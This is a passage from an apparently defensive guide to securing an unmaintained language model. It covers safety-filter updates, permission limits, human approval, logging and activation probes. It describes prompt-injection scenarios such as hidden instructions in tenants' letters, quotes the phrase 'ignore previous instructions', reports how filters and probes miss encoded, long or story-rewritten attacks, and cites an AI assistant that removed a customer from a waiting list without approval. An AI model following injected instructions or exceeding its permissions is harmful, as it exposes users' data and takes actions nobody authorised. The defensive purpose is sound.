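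Next, three large language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak, the software works out rewriting rules from the staff's examples and applies them to plain requests drawn from more than 100,000 that Sangfor has already labelled. For a new category, the models imitate the staff's examples and also write harmless messages on the same subject. Without the harmless half, the filter might learn to block everything in classical Chinese, or every mention of gambling.

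The software checks the format and label of each example, using the boundary that the staff described. It also checks the batch as a whole. For instance, the examples of a new jailbreak have to cover all ten of Sangfor's categories of harm. Examples that fail go back to be rewritten.

The current filter then judges every example eight times. The software calls an example hard if the filter gets it wrong at least once, or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. It keeps all the hard examples but only some of the easy ones, with a larger share from the side, harmful or harmless, that the filter already handles well, because the filter's mistakes on a given topic tend to go in one direction. Before its updates, the filter caught 43 per cent of harmful gambling requests and blocked 67 per cent of harmless role-play. Training on the hard examples alone gave an F1 score of 90.1 on gambling,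 compared with 98.6 for Sangfor's mixture of hard and easy examples.

Using all 4,000 examples worked almost as well on gambling, at 97.3, and just as well on role-play. Rebalancing therefore mainly saves computing time, and a small deployer copying the process could skip it.

For each update, Sangfor trains a new filter from the original base model on the data it has kept from every round. This keeps the filter from forgetting earlier threats and prevents a failed round from affecting the next one. Sangfor releases the new version if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the software writes new examples and tries again. Any other result leads to a corrective stage of reinforcement learning, which penalises missed harm more heavily than false alarms. Staff take over after a second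 failure.

The 5-point allowance applies to each update separately, so small losses could add up over many updates. Sangfor's results don't show this happening, but a deployer that copies the rule should also compare each new version with the best earlier score.

### Results on new threats

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor identified 15 threats that its filter had missed, and the new update process fixed 14 of them. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours per threat under the old manual process. The F1 score rose most, from 21.56 to 98.98, on false territorial claims, such as a question that assumes Chongqing is part of South Korea.

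Ming and colleagues report detailed scores for six of the threats and compare Sangfor's filter with public filters that nobody had updated. They also tested the method from *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which detects unusual prompts and trains the filter on them. The table gives F1 scores.

| Threat | Sangfor, before updates | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen3Guard 8B | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | AdaptiveGuard | Sangfor, after six updates |
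|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 59.5 | 93.4 | 89.0 | 93.6 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 0.9 | 21.2 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 66.7 | 55.4 | 88.8 | 70.1 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 28.8 | 63.2 | 84.2 | 86.4 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 68.3 | 86.3 | 86.5 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 52.2 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 92.5 | 97.0 |

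The first column of scores makes the improvement look larger than it would be on ordinary traffic, because Sangfor built the test sets partly from its old filter's mistakes. The comparison with public filters is also flawed, because Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the country where it operates, which most public filters were never meant to enforce. Llama Guard's score of 0.9 on territorial claims is therefore poor evidence that the filter has become outdated.

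Three other test sets give a fairer comparison because their attacks come from other researchers' papers and Sangfor did not train on them. On classical Chinese, the updated filter scored 94.0 and the best unchanged one 79.4. On role-play and logical notation, the unchanged Qwen3Guard 8B came within a point of the updated filter, scoring 96.9 against 97.1 and 91.4 against 92.4. These sets contain only harmful prompts, so they don't measure false alarms. On Sangfor's own role-play traffic, which includes harmless messages, the gap was more than 11 points. Updates may therefore help deployers partly by reducing how often users are wrongly blocked.

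The process handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it would miss an attacker who escalates gradually over several turns. It failed to close only one threat, which used a language with little available text, because the models that write the training examples are weak in such languages. Two of the eight authors work for Sangfor, and the lead author did the work as an intern there. The test sets are public, so other researchers can check the F1 scores, but nobody outside the company can easily check the production figures.

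### What a year of updates would cost

Fifteen threats in two months is a rate of 90 a year. Each basic training run takes about 6 hours on eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors, or 48 GPU-hours. Two of the six detailed updates also needed the corrective stage, which adds about 8 hours, or 64 GPU-hours if it uses all eight processors. The table scales these figures to Sangfor's rate and to a deployer that must handle only five new threats a year.

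| | Per threat | 90 threats a year | 5 threats a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time to confirm and describe the threat | 2 hours | 180 hours | 10 hours |
| Basic training runs | 48 GPU-hours | 4,320 GPU-hours | 240 GPU-hours |
| Corrective stage, for a third of threats | 64 GPU-hours | 1,920 GPU-hours | 107 GPU-hours |
| Training examples to write | 4,000 | 360,000 | 20,000 |

Assuming a round figure of $3 an hour to rent an H100, the basic training runs would cost about $13,000 a year at Sangfor's rate, and the corrective stage would add nearly $6,000. A medium-sized company could pay this. The 180 staff hours are about five weeks of one person's time. At five threats a year, computing would cost around $1,000 in total.

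These figures leave out the most expensive parts, including the staff who look for new threats and the threats that the process fails to close. At Sangfor's failure rate, six threats a year would go back to a manual process that takes 40 to 90 hours for each. Sangfor also started with about 200,000 training records and its pool of labelled requests, which a small deployer would have to buy or build.

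A small service also gets too little traffic to find threats this way. If the housing association's chatbot received one gambling request a month, collecting 30 would take two and a half years. A small deployer could afford Sangfor's computing but would probably lack the data and staff to make it useful. It needs a method that requires less data and fewer staff.

### Editing a written policy

A deployer can update a policy-reading guard by editing the text of its policy. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber uses for its customer-facing assistants. A general-purpose open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads a list of what the assistant may do, then allows or blocks each message.

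The team tested this on messages to and from four kinds of assistant, including ones for banking and travel. When the filter had only a general description of the assistant, it approved 25.0 per cent of the messages it should have blocked. Adding a list of permitted tasks reduced this to 9.9 per cent, and revising the wording once, based on the filter's mistakes, reduced it to 4.7 per cent. In all three cases, the filter wrongly blocked just under 4 per cent of legitimate messages. The test's labels came from the same list that the filter was given, so the true error rates are probably higher.

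A list of forbidden tasks did much worse when the filter had no other information, letting through 49.0 per cent. A list of permitted tasks also suits a deployer with little time, because it needs fewer updates. The housing association doesn't have to know about gambling requests to block them, since gambling isn't on its list. It has to edit the list when the chatbot's job changes, which it will know about in advance.

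Uber's staff always edit a copy of the live policy, test it on examples they didn't use to write the change, and have someone else review it. The new version then runs in shadow mode, where it judges real messages without blocking any. After that, Uber lets it block messages in a limited share of traffic. The old version stays available in case something goes wrong. A small team can do all of this with a text file and a few hundred saved test cases.

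The model that reads the policy has to be fairly capable. In Uber's comparison, the 30-billion-parameter model blocked no more than 1 per cent of legitimate requests, while Qwen3-8B blocked between 7 and 15 per cent. The larger model needs about 30 gigabytes of memory even when compressed. Pal and colleagues didn't test the filter against instructions hidden in documents, so the association would need a separate guard for letters that tenants upload.

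### Adapters and specialist classifiers

Some attacks will get past the policy because the guard doesn't recognise their form, and only more training can fix this. Yang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 8B caught 72 per cent of plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 12 per cent when the prompts were in Base64, a simple way of encoding text.

AdaptiveGuard shows how little computing it can take to update a filter. Yang and colleagues, working with the Australian toll-road company Transurban, built the filter from GPT-2, an old language model with only 137 million parameters. The first training took 1.5 hours on one consumer graphics card. For each of ten new jailbreak methods, they then updated the filter on about 50 prompts, one at a time, training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Each update took 0.6 seconds, and the filter typically reached its best detection rate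 after two updates. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts was 85 afterwards, compared with 80 when the team retrained all the weights.

These results may overstate how well the updated filter works, because every prompt in the updates was an attack and the detection rate counts only harmful prompts. One of the ten attack methods translates requests into Zulu, and Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the updated filter would also block harmless questions in Zulu. Blocking them would be a serious fault for a landlord with Zulu-speaking tenants. A deployer that updates a filter this way should include harmless examples in the same form as the attacks, as Sangfor does.

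The method also depends on detecting unusual prompts. In Ming and colleagues' comparison, AdaptiveGuard's detector never flagged the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, which read like ordinary text, so the filter was never updated to catch them. AdaptiveGuard did much better on the three jailbreaks, ending within about 5 points of Sangfor's filter, though Ming and colleagues had helped it by supplying all of Sangfor's new training examples.

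A deployer can also leave the existing filter alone and train a new classifier for each new kind of threat. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built five such classifiers with 600 million parameters each, and a router that selects which of them should check a message. To add a sixth, a deployer would train the new classifier and update the router on a fifth of the data from all areas.

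When the team introduced the areas one by one, ordinary filters trained on each in turn became worse at identifying the earlier kinds of harm. The specialists declined less. But when all the data were available from the start, the best specialist version had an average F1 of 71.0 across categories, compared with 70.5 for the best single filter. Specialists are therefore most useful to a deployer that lost or never had the filter's original training data, and so can't retrain on everything as Sangfor does.

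The router is a weak point, because a message it classifies as harmless never reaches a specialist. With only one or two specialists, running them on every message is simpler, although each will add some false alarms.

### Sharing or buying updates

Most deployers face many of the same jailbreaks, so finding and fixing them separately wastes effort. When one of Sangfor's customers reports a new threat, the others get the improved filter too. A deployer can get similar benefits by buying a filter or by moving to newer public guards as developers release them.

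Software can also collect new attacks automatically. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that searches for newly published jailbreak datasets at an interval the user chooses, such as weekly or monthly, and adds them to its reference material. This removes much of the work of finding new attacks, but it also removes the human check that Sangfor kept, so someone could get mislabelled examples into the filter by publishing them.

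Buying a filter makes the deployer dependent on a vendor again, as paying for third-party support of old software does. Before signing, the deployer should ask whether it can stay on a fixed version, how much warning it will get before a change, and whether it can keep the last version if the vendor closes. Perspective's users could not stay on a fixed version. No shared filter will include the housing association's own rules, so the association would still need its written policy.

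### Finding a filter's errors without reading private messages

All these methods depend on knowing what the filter gets wrong, which normally means reading users' messages. Contracts or privacy rules may forbid that. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested using a second model at Microsoft to predict whether a filter's decision on a message was correct. They trained or prompted this model using labelled public data. It can then check private messages without anyone seeing them.

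The study used 13 datasets and tested each predictor on a dataset it had not seen. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 2B made the right decision 58 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 correctly predicted whether the filter was right 84 per cent of the time. Because a filter's decision is either safe or unsafe, a model that can detect a wrong decision can also supply the right one. The result therefore mostly means that GPT-5.4 is a better judge than the filter, and it has the same privacy problem as any hosted judge.

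Smaller models that a deployer can run itself did less well, but they were still useful for ranking decisions by reliability. A deployer could accept the highest-ranked 37.5 to 52 per cent of decisions with an error rate of 15 per cent, and send the rest to a stronger automated check. The predictions are no good for measuring the filter's accuracy, because even the best predictor's confidence was off by about 20 percentage points on average.

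Some privacy rules bar even software from reading the original text. For those cases, the team tried replacing each message with a scrambled numerical fingerprint. For two of the three filters, this left fewer than 2 per cent of decisions usable at an error rate of 10 per cent.

The housing association could run a small predictor on its own server and record only how many doubtful decisions the filter makes on each subject. If the number rose for questions about rent arrears, staff would know to write new test cases about arrears, and they could do so without opening any tenant's letters. The rise wouldn't prove that the filter was failing, since tenants might just be asking their questions in new ways.

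## Limiting what the model can do and monitoring its use

Limits on what a model can do are especially useful when the model is unmaintained because, unlike filters, they don't need updating as attacks change. If the housing association's chatbot has no connection to the payments system, even a new jailbreak can't make it pay anyone.

### Why filters are weaker when the model has tools

A chatbot without tools can do harm only through what it writes, all of which a filter can check, but one with tools can also do harm through a series of actions that each look ordinary. Suppose a letter contains hidden instructions, and the chatbot follows them by looking up a tenant's record, summarising it and emailing the summary to an address in the letter. The association's staff do all three things every day. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is about this problem, and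 *Trident* (2026) gives a financial example of several payments that each stay under a cap but together exceed it. A filter that judges one step at a time would let all of them through.

David C explains why language models are vulnerable to prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts the next token from all the text it has received and makes no firm distinction between instructions and data. He warns against relying on filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can reword them endlessly. He advises designers to assume instead that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to restrict the tools with ordinary software. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends labelling untrusted data with its source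 and checking tool calls outside the model.

### Limits outside the model

The table lists the main limits. All of them work on a model that nobody can retrain.

| Limit | Harm it prevents | Cost in usefulness | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower task | Use of the model for unrelated purposes | Users need another route for other questions | The attack fits the task, such as a false repair request |
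| Fixed output format | Unexpected text, links or commands reaching a user or program | No explanations or unusual answers | The model picks a permitted but wrong value |
| Least-privilege access | Leaks of, or changes to, records the task doesn't need | Some legitimate requests need staff | Staff add permissions and never remove them |
| Sandbox | Damage to other systems by code the model runs | Each new tool needs configuring | Someone configures it wrongly |
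| No outbound network | Data sent to an outsider | No web search or live information | Data leaves by a permitted route, such as email |
| Spending and rate limits | Huge bills, mass mailings, rapid repeated attacks | Heavy users get cut off | One serious action stays under the limit |
| Human approval | Irreversible actions that nobody wanted | Staff time and delay | Reviewers approve without looking |

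A fixed output format works best when the software enforces it. With constrained decoding, the runtime lets the model produce only tokens that fit a given pattern. The chatbot could read a tenant's letter and return one of four labels, "repair", "rent", "complaint" or "other", and ordinary code would then decide what to do. Hidden instructions in the letter could still cause the wrong label, but they couldn't make the chatbot write an email.

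Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. The association could have its software, not the model, add the logged-in tenant's account number to every database search, so that the chatbot can't retrieve a neighbour's arrears even if someone gets it to try. The software should also check permission at every call. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, points out that an attacker can exploit a permission that was checked only when the system started.

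Sandboxes take more upkeep, and the association would need one only if the model ran code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. An orphaned model with a fixed job needs few new capabilities, so its sandbox would take less upkeep than a programming assistant's.

Rate limits mostly slow attackers down. If a jailbreak works once in 100 attempts, an attacker limited to 20 messages a day needs five days on average to succeed. That gives staff time to notice the failed attempts, but only if someone is checking for them. The association should also cap total use of the service, because an attacker can open several accounts.

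### Human approval

A person should approve any action that can't be undone before the model takes it. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, August 2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and couldn't reverse the removal.

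People become poor reviewers when they have to approve too many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test that the technology blog Hyrax attributes to Anthropic, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

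Badly designed approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and users' files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions without review, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

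A deployer should ask for approval rarely and show the reviewer enough to decide. For an outgoing email, the reviewer should see the recipient, the full text, any attachments and the source of each. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends also showing whether an action can be undone. The deployer has to decide in advance which actions need approval, because a hijacked model could otherwise exempt its own actions.

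An action can often be made reversible instead. If the association's software waits 24 hours before it cancels a repair, and texts the tenant in the meantime, the tenant can stop a mistaken cancellation without taking up staff time. This wouldn't help with a leaked record, because disclosure can't be undone.

### Separating instructions from untrusted data

The most thoroughly tested designs keep untrusted text away from the component that chooses actions. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and can call tools. A second model, the reader, processes the untrusted text but has no tools. The software stores the text under a label, and the planner uses that label to refer to the text without receiving its contents.

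Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how Microsoft's version, FIDES, can handle a request to check three emails and add any meeting to a calendar:

1. The software fetches the emails, marks their contents as untrusted and gives the planner only labels for them.
2. The planner asks the reader whether there is a meeting request, and the reader may answer only yes or no.
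3. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the reader to extract the date and participants, which stay hidden from the planner under another label.
4. The software checks the calendar action against its policy, inserts the hidden details and creates the event.

An attacker who controls an email can make the reader give a false answer, but can't give the planner new instructions. The attacker can still choose the details of the meeting, so the policy has to limit what the software does with them.

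Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's hijacking tests. An ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks, and FIDES with policy checks carried out none. Without attacks, however, it completed 52.5 per cent of banking tasks, compared with 98.8 per cent for the ordinary agent. On office tasks, it completed 59 per cent and the ordinary agent 75 per cent. Many of the failures were by design. For example, FIDES blocked payments after reading an untrusted file, even when the user had asked it to follow the file's instructions.

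CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, writes its whole plan before it reads any untrusted text. This is secure, but *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that such designs are less suitable for long tasks in which an agent has to revise its strategy as it learns more.

*Trident* tries to recover some of this lost usefulness. Its planner can make new plans after receiving limited answers from the reader, and a third model writes the rules for the task from trusted information alone. Ordinary software checks every action. The paper compares this design with others on AgentDojo and on ReplanInject, a new set of 45 tasks, nearly all of which require the agent to change its plan after reading untrusted text. The results below are for GPT-4.1 under attack, with every request for approval granted.

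| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject tasks completed | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 26.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 46.0% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

On ReplanInject, no attack succeeded against Trident, or against FIDES with approvals, if the reviewer rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. A real reviewer would do worse, but Trident asked for approval only about once per task, and fewer than one in ten requests showed an attacker's action.

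The exact ranking is uncertain because the Trident team ran the comparison. Even without attacks, FIDES completed only 25.8 per cent of AgentDojo tasks in the team's tests, compared with 41 to 59 per cent in Microsoft's tests, depending on the type of task. The two sets of tests also used different models and settings. In both papers, strict separation stopped nearly all the attacks tested but also prevented the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks.

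*Trident* also tests two open-weight models, which are closer to what the deployer of an orphaned model would run. On ReplanInject, the share of attacks that succeeded against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 62.5 to 4.8 per cent with every request granted, and the share of tasks it completed under attack rose from 23.3 to 55.2 per cent. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, attack success fell from 26.0 to 3.9 per cent. An older model would probably complete fewer tasks, since many of Trident's failures came from the planner choosing the wrong record, value or tool. Security should suffer less, because software outside the model checks each action.

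Trident can also cap how much the untrusted text influences the plan. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so a cap of *b* bits limits an attacker to at most 2ᵇ possible courses of action, or eight for a three-bit cap. This guarantee is loose, because typical ReplanInject runs used 19 to 26 bits for the reader's answers alone, and 20 bits allow more than a million courses. The caps were set too high to take effect in the main tests, so the protection came from the rules, the approvals and hiding the untrusted text.

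Trident cost $0.10 to $0.24 per ReplanInject task, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent. A small deployer with a fixed process can avoid much of this expense by writing the plan as ordinary code and using the old model only as the reader. This four-label design, described earlier, suits routine letters better than open-ended requests.

### What to log and watch

When a deployer runs downloaded weights on its own servers, nobody else can monitor the model's use. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* notes that a site hosting the files may be unable to see what happens after a download. Deployers also have little agreed practice to follow. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that experts wanted monitoring standards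 and were often unsure what to measure.

For each request, the deployer should record:

- the time, a code for the user, and the versions of the model, prompt, runtime and filters
- each filter's verdict and score, and whether the model refused
- every attempted tool call, with its arguments, its result and the name of anyone who approved it
- the computing time or money spent

The software that carries out the model's actions should write the log, since the model's own account may be wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate advises giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete logs.

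| Signal | What a change may mean | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | A rise may mean a new kind of request. A fall may mean a jailbreak or a faulty runtime update | Read a sample and rerun the fixed tests |
| Filter hits | Many from one user suggest an attack. Many from different users suggest false alarms | Suspend the user, or check the threshold |
| Unusual inputs | A new language, encoded text or a high novelty score suggests a use the tests didn't cover | Write new test cases |
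| Tool calls | Blocked calls, new recipients or unusually large searches suggest hijacking | Suspend the tool and investigate |

Blocked and failed tool calls deserve the fastest response. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed calls can reveal it before it succeeds. Monitoring these calls works best when permissions are tight, because a hijacked model with broad access can carry out an attack without making a forbidden call.

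For the other signals, the deployer needs to know what normal variation looks like. Suppose the chatbot receives 1,000 messages a day and refuses 2 per cent of them. If the messages are independent, the daily number of refusals has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

The count would rarely fall below 7 or rise above 33, three standard deviations from the mean, by chance alone. Real traffic varies more, for instance when rent is due, so the association should check these limits against a few months of its own records before setting an alert.

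Each alert also needs a named person to handle it and a written procedure for responding. Participants in NIST's workshops said it was often unclear what to do once monitoring had found an anomaly. At the association, a security officer could handle blocked tool calls, and housing staff could read samples of refusals. If each alert takes ten minutes and staff have an hour a day, they can handle about six alerts a day. There may be nobody on duty at night, so the software should suspend a tool automatically after, say, three blocked calls in one conversation.

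### Switching off and falling back

An off switch should work by cancelling the model's credentials and stopping its server. An instruction in the prompt isn't enough, because the model may not follow it. Staff also have to cancel any queued emails or other actions, which could otherwise go ahead after the model has stopped.

Most incidents don't require a complete shutdown. The association could first remove the tools that send messages or change records, leaving a chatbot that only answers questions. If that isn't enough, it could replace the chatbot with a web form that sends requests to staff. It should practise each step every few months, since a form that nobody has used for two years may no longer work.

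The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends being able to return to an earlier version that worked. For an orphaned model, this helps if a new prompt, filter or runtime caused the fault, but not if someone discovers a new jailbreak, because the earlier version has the same weights.

### Privacy limits on logs

Full logs make incidents easier to investigate, but they create a second copy of everything users send. The association's logs would contain eviction letters, medical details and rent arrears. Removing names doesn't solve this. Rao and colleagues report that times and details of activity can be enough to identify someone.

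A reasonable compromise is to keep daily counts for years, records of tool calls for months, and the text of ordinary messages for perhaps 30 days. Staff can keep flagged conversations until they resolve them. Only incident investigators should be able to read the text, and the system should record each time they do. If messages are deleted this early, staff may be unable to reconstruct an attack that they discover after two months.

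The deployer can also keep some private data away from the model. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) replaces sensitive values with reference codes, and a trusted program outside the model controls the actions that use them. Prompt logs would then contain codes in place of most account numbers, though the model still receives short summaries with selected information. Attackers succeeded in 0.64 per cent of the paper's AgentDojo tests.

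### The same model in two jobs

Suppose the association uses one unmaintained model for two jobs. One copy summarises internal documents for staff and has no tools. The other reads emails from tenants, looks up their records and sends replies.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to compare the summariser and the email assistant using three properties: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent with all three shouldn't work without supervision, and the email assistant has all three. The summariser has access to private data and may read untrusted text, since an internal file can include a contractor's report, but it can't send anything.

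| | Document summariser | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Only the document that the user opens | Only the sender's own tenancy record |
| Tools | None | Look up a record and draft a reply |
| Output | Plain text with no active links | A reply to the original sender only, with no attachments |
| Network | None | The association's mail and records systems |
| Limits on use | Document length and requests per user | Also replies per sender and per day |
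| Human check | The user reads the original before any important decision | Staff approve every reply |
| Monitoring | Weekly samples and error counts | Immediate alerts for blocked calls, and daily samples |
| Fallback | Staff read the document | Staff answer the email |
| Main remaining risks | Missing, false or outdated information | The same, plus forged senders and careless approval |

An email might contain hidden instructions to send another tenant's file to the attacker. An unprotected assistant might follow them, but with these limits the software blocks access to the other tenant's record and alerts the security officer. This follows David C's recommendation that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An attacker who forges a tenant's email address could still get that tenant's details into a draft, though the reply would normally go to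 the real tenant. An attacker who has taken over the tenant's account would receive the reply.

Staff approval adds less protection than the restrictions on records and recipients. If staff noticed only 13.6 per cent of dangerous replies, as the testers did with commands, most would go out. The restrictions work equally well however many emails staff have already checked that day. The Australian Signals Directorate advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and replies about debts or evictions don't qualify. The association should send emails on those subjects straight to staff and let the old model draft only routine replies, such as confirming a repair appointment.

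The summariser needs much less protection, but limiting its tools can't make its summaries accurate. Hidden instructions in a contractor's report could make the model leave out a gas leak without taking any forbidden action. *Trident* doesn't prevent this either. Staff can use the summaries to decide which reports to read first, but they should read every gas safety report themselves.

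## Monitoring and changing the model through its weights

Filters and access limits leave the model unchanged. A deployer that holds the weights can also read the model's activations while it runs, or change how it behaves. Neither requires the developer's training data, and a single graphics processor is often sufficient.

### Building a probe

When a model reads a message, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe classifies the message from these numbers, so it reuses work the model has already done. Suppose the housing association wants to detect requests for another tenant's personal details:

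1. Staff label a few hundred such requests, and at least as many harmless messages on the same subjects.
2. The software runs each message through the model and saves the activations from one layer, often only those for the last token. Call this list *h*.
3. Training finds a list of weights *w* and a number *b* that make *p*, in the formula below, close to 1 for the harmful requests and close to 0 for the rest.
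4. Staff choose a threshold for *p* using messages left out of the training.
5. They test the probe on messages from a different source.

*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The term *w*·*h* is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. If *w*·*h* + *b* is 2, *p* is about 0.88, and if it is −2, *p* is about 0.12.

A probe fits only one set of weights, so the deployer has to test it again, and probably retrain it, after fine-tuning or compressing the model. An orphaned model seldom changes, so this work comes up less often. Some runtimes return only text, so an engineer has to add code that saves the activations for the probe.

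### Probes compared with guard models

Khatri and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with three public collections of harmful and harmless text. On AEGIS 2.0, their probe had an F1 score of 83.5, compared with 81.9 for WildGuard and 77.3 for Llama Guard 3. On BeaverTails, it scored 82.7, below WildGuard's 84.4 and the best guard model's 89.9. The probe ran in under a millisecond and had 12.6 million parameters, while the guard models had 7 or 8 billion.

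The comparison favors the probe because Khatri and colleagues trained it on the same collections they tested it on, and took the guards' scores from other papers. The probe scored 99.1 on a third collection, WildJailbreak, but the team left out the jailbreaks and tested it only on plainly worded requests. The probe is also a six-layer network, which is more complex than the formula above.

Probes often do much worse on unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were more than 98 per cent accurate on familiar datasets but detected between 0 and 43 per cent of the harmful prompts in two new ones. When the team replaced the harmful part of each prompt, turning "How to make a bomb" into a question about making bread, the probes still flagged most of the harmless versions. They had learned the phrasing of the harmful prompts and trigger words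 such as "kill". A simple word-counting classifier did almost as well on the familiar data, so a high score there is little evidence that a probe detects harm.

Google DeepMind had to address a similar weakness before it used probes to screen requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a simple probe missed 99 per cent of attacks hidden in very long prompts. The probe averaged its score over all the tokens, so one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code barely changed the result. The probe they chose instead scores every run of ten tokens and uses the highest score.

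| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the Gemini judge and was about as accurate overall, but it missed twice as many of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The best results came from using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Taking the highest score also carries a risk, because a long prompt has more chances to trigger a false alarm. One variant flagged 82 per cent of long harmless prompts.

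There is a cheap way to make probes work better on new data. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify it as malicious or benign. The software reads the activations at the end of this instruction and then discards it, so the user's answer doesn't change. On collections left out of the training, this raised the AUC by 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.6 for a Qwen model. (AUC is the chance that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one, and 50 per cent is no better than guessing.)

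Probes are a poor way to enforce an organisation's own rules. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested probes and guards by giving them a written rule and a case to judge by it. Deleting the rule or swapping it for another barely affected the accuracy of any of them. One policy-reading guard cited the right clause more than 90 per cent of the time, yet hardly changed its verdict when that clause was replaced with a permissive one. Only step-by-step reasoning avoided the problem in the study. Uber's filter did respond to changes in its policy, so the problem isn't universal. The association should test its own guard by reversing a rule and checking whether the verdicts change.

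Sadhu and colleagues also built a probe from only ten labelled pairs per collection. Its average AUC was 85 per cent on familiar collections and 73 per cent on new ones, where a word-counting classifier did equally well. A threshold set on one subject gave far too many false alarms on others, so a deployer has to set one for each subject.

A deployer may not need a probe to detect factual errors. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that the probabilities a model gave its own words indicated errors better than a probe did in six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters. Most runtimes can already supply these probabilities. However, they won't reliably reveal statements based on outdated law, because a model may give those high probabilities too.

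### Learned prefixes

The smallest trained patch is a learned prefix, a set of vectors that the software places before every message. Each vector takes the place of a token but needn't correspond to a real word. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that vendors send customers such prefixes between major releases, much as software companies send security patches. A deployer without a vendor can make its own, because the method needs only the old model's weights and a safer model, which can be from another family, to supply good answers.

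Arif and colleagues start with 50 vectors copied from a short written instruction, such as "Generate safe responses". They first train the vectors to make the old model imitate the safer model's answers. They then show the old model pairs of answers, one from each model, and adjust the vectors to make the safer answer more likely. A filter removes pairs in which the two answers are about equally safe or the safer one is still unsafe. The model's own weights stay frozen. For Llama 2 7B, the patch has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 values, about 0.003 per cent of the model. Training took 1.7 GPU-hours on 1,079 examples.

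The team tested the patches on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Toxic rate, unpatched | With a written instruction | With the prefix | MMLU, unpatched | MMLU, with the prefix |
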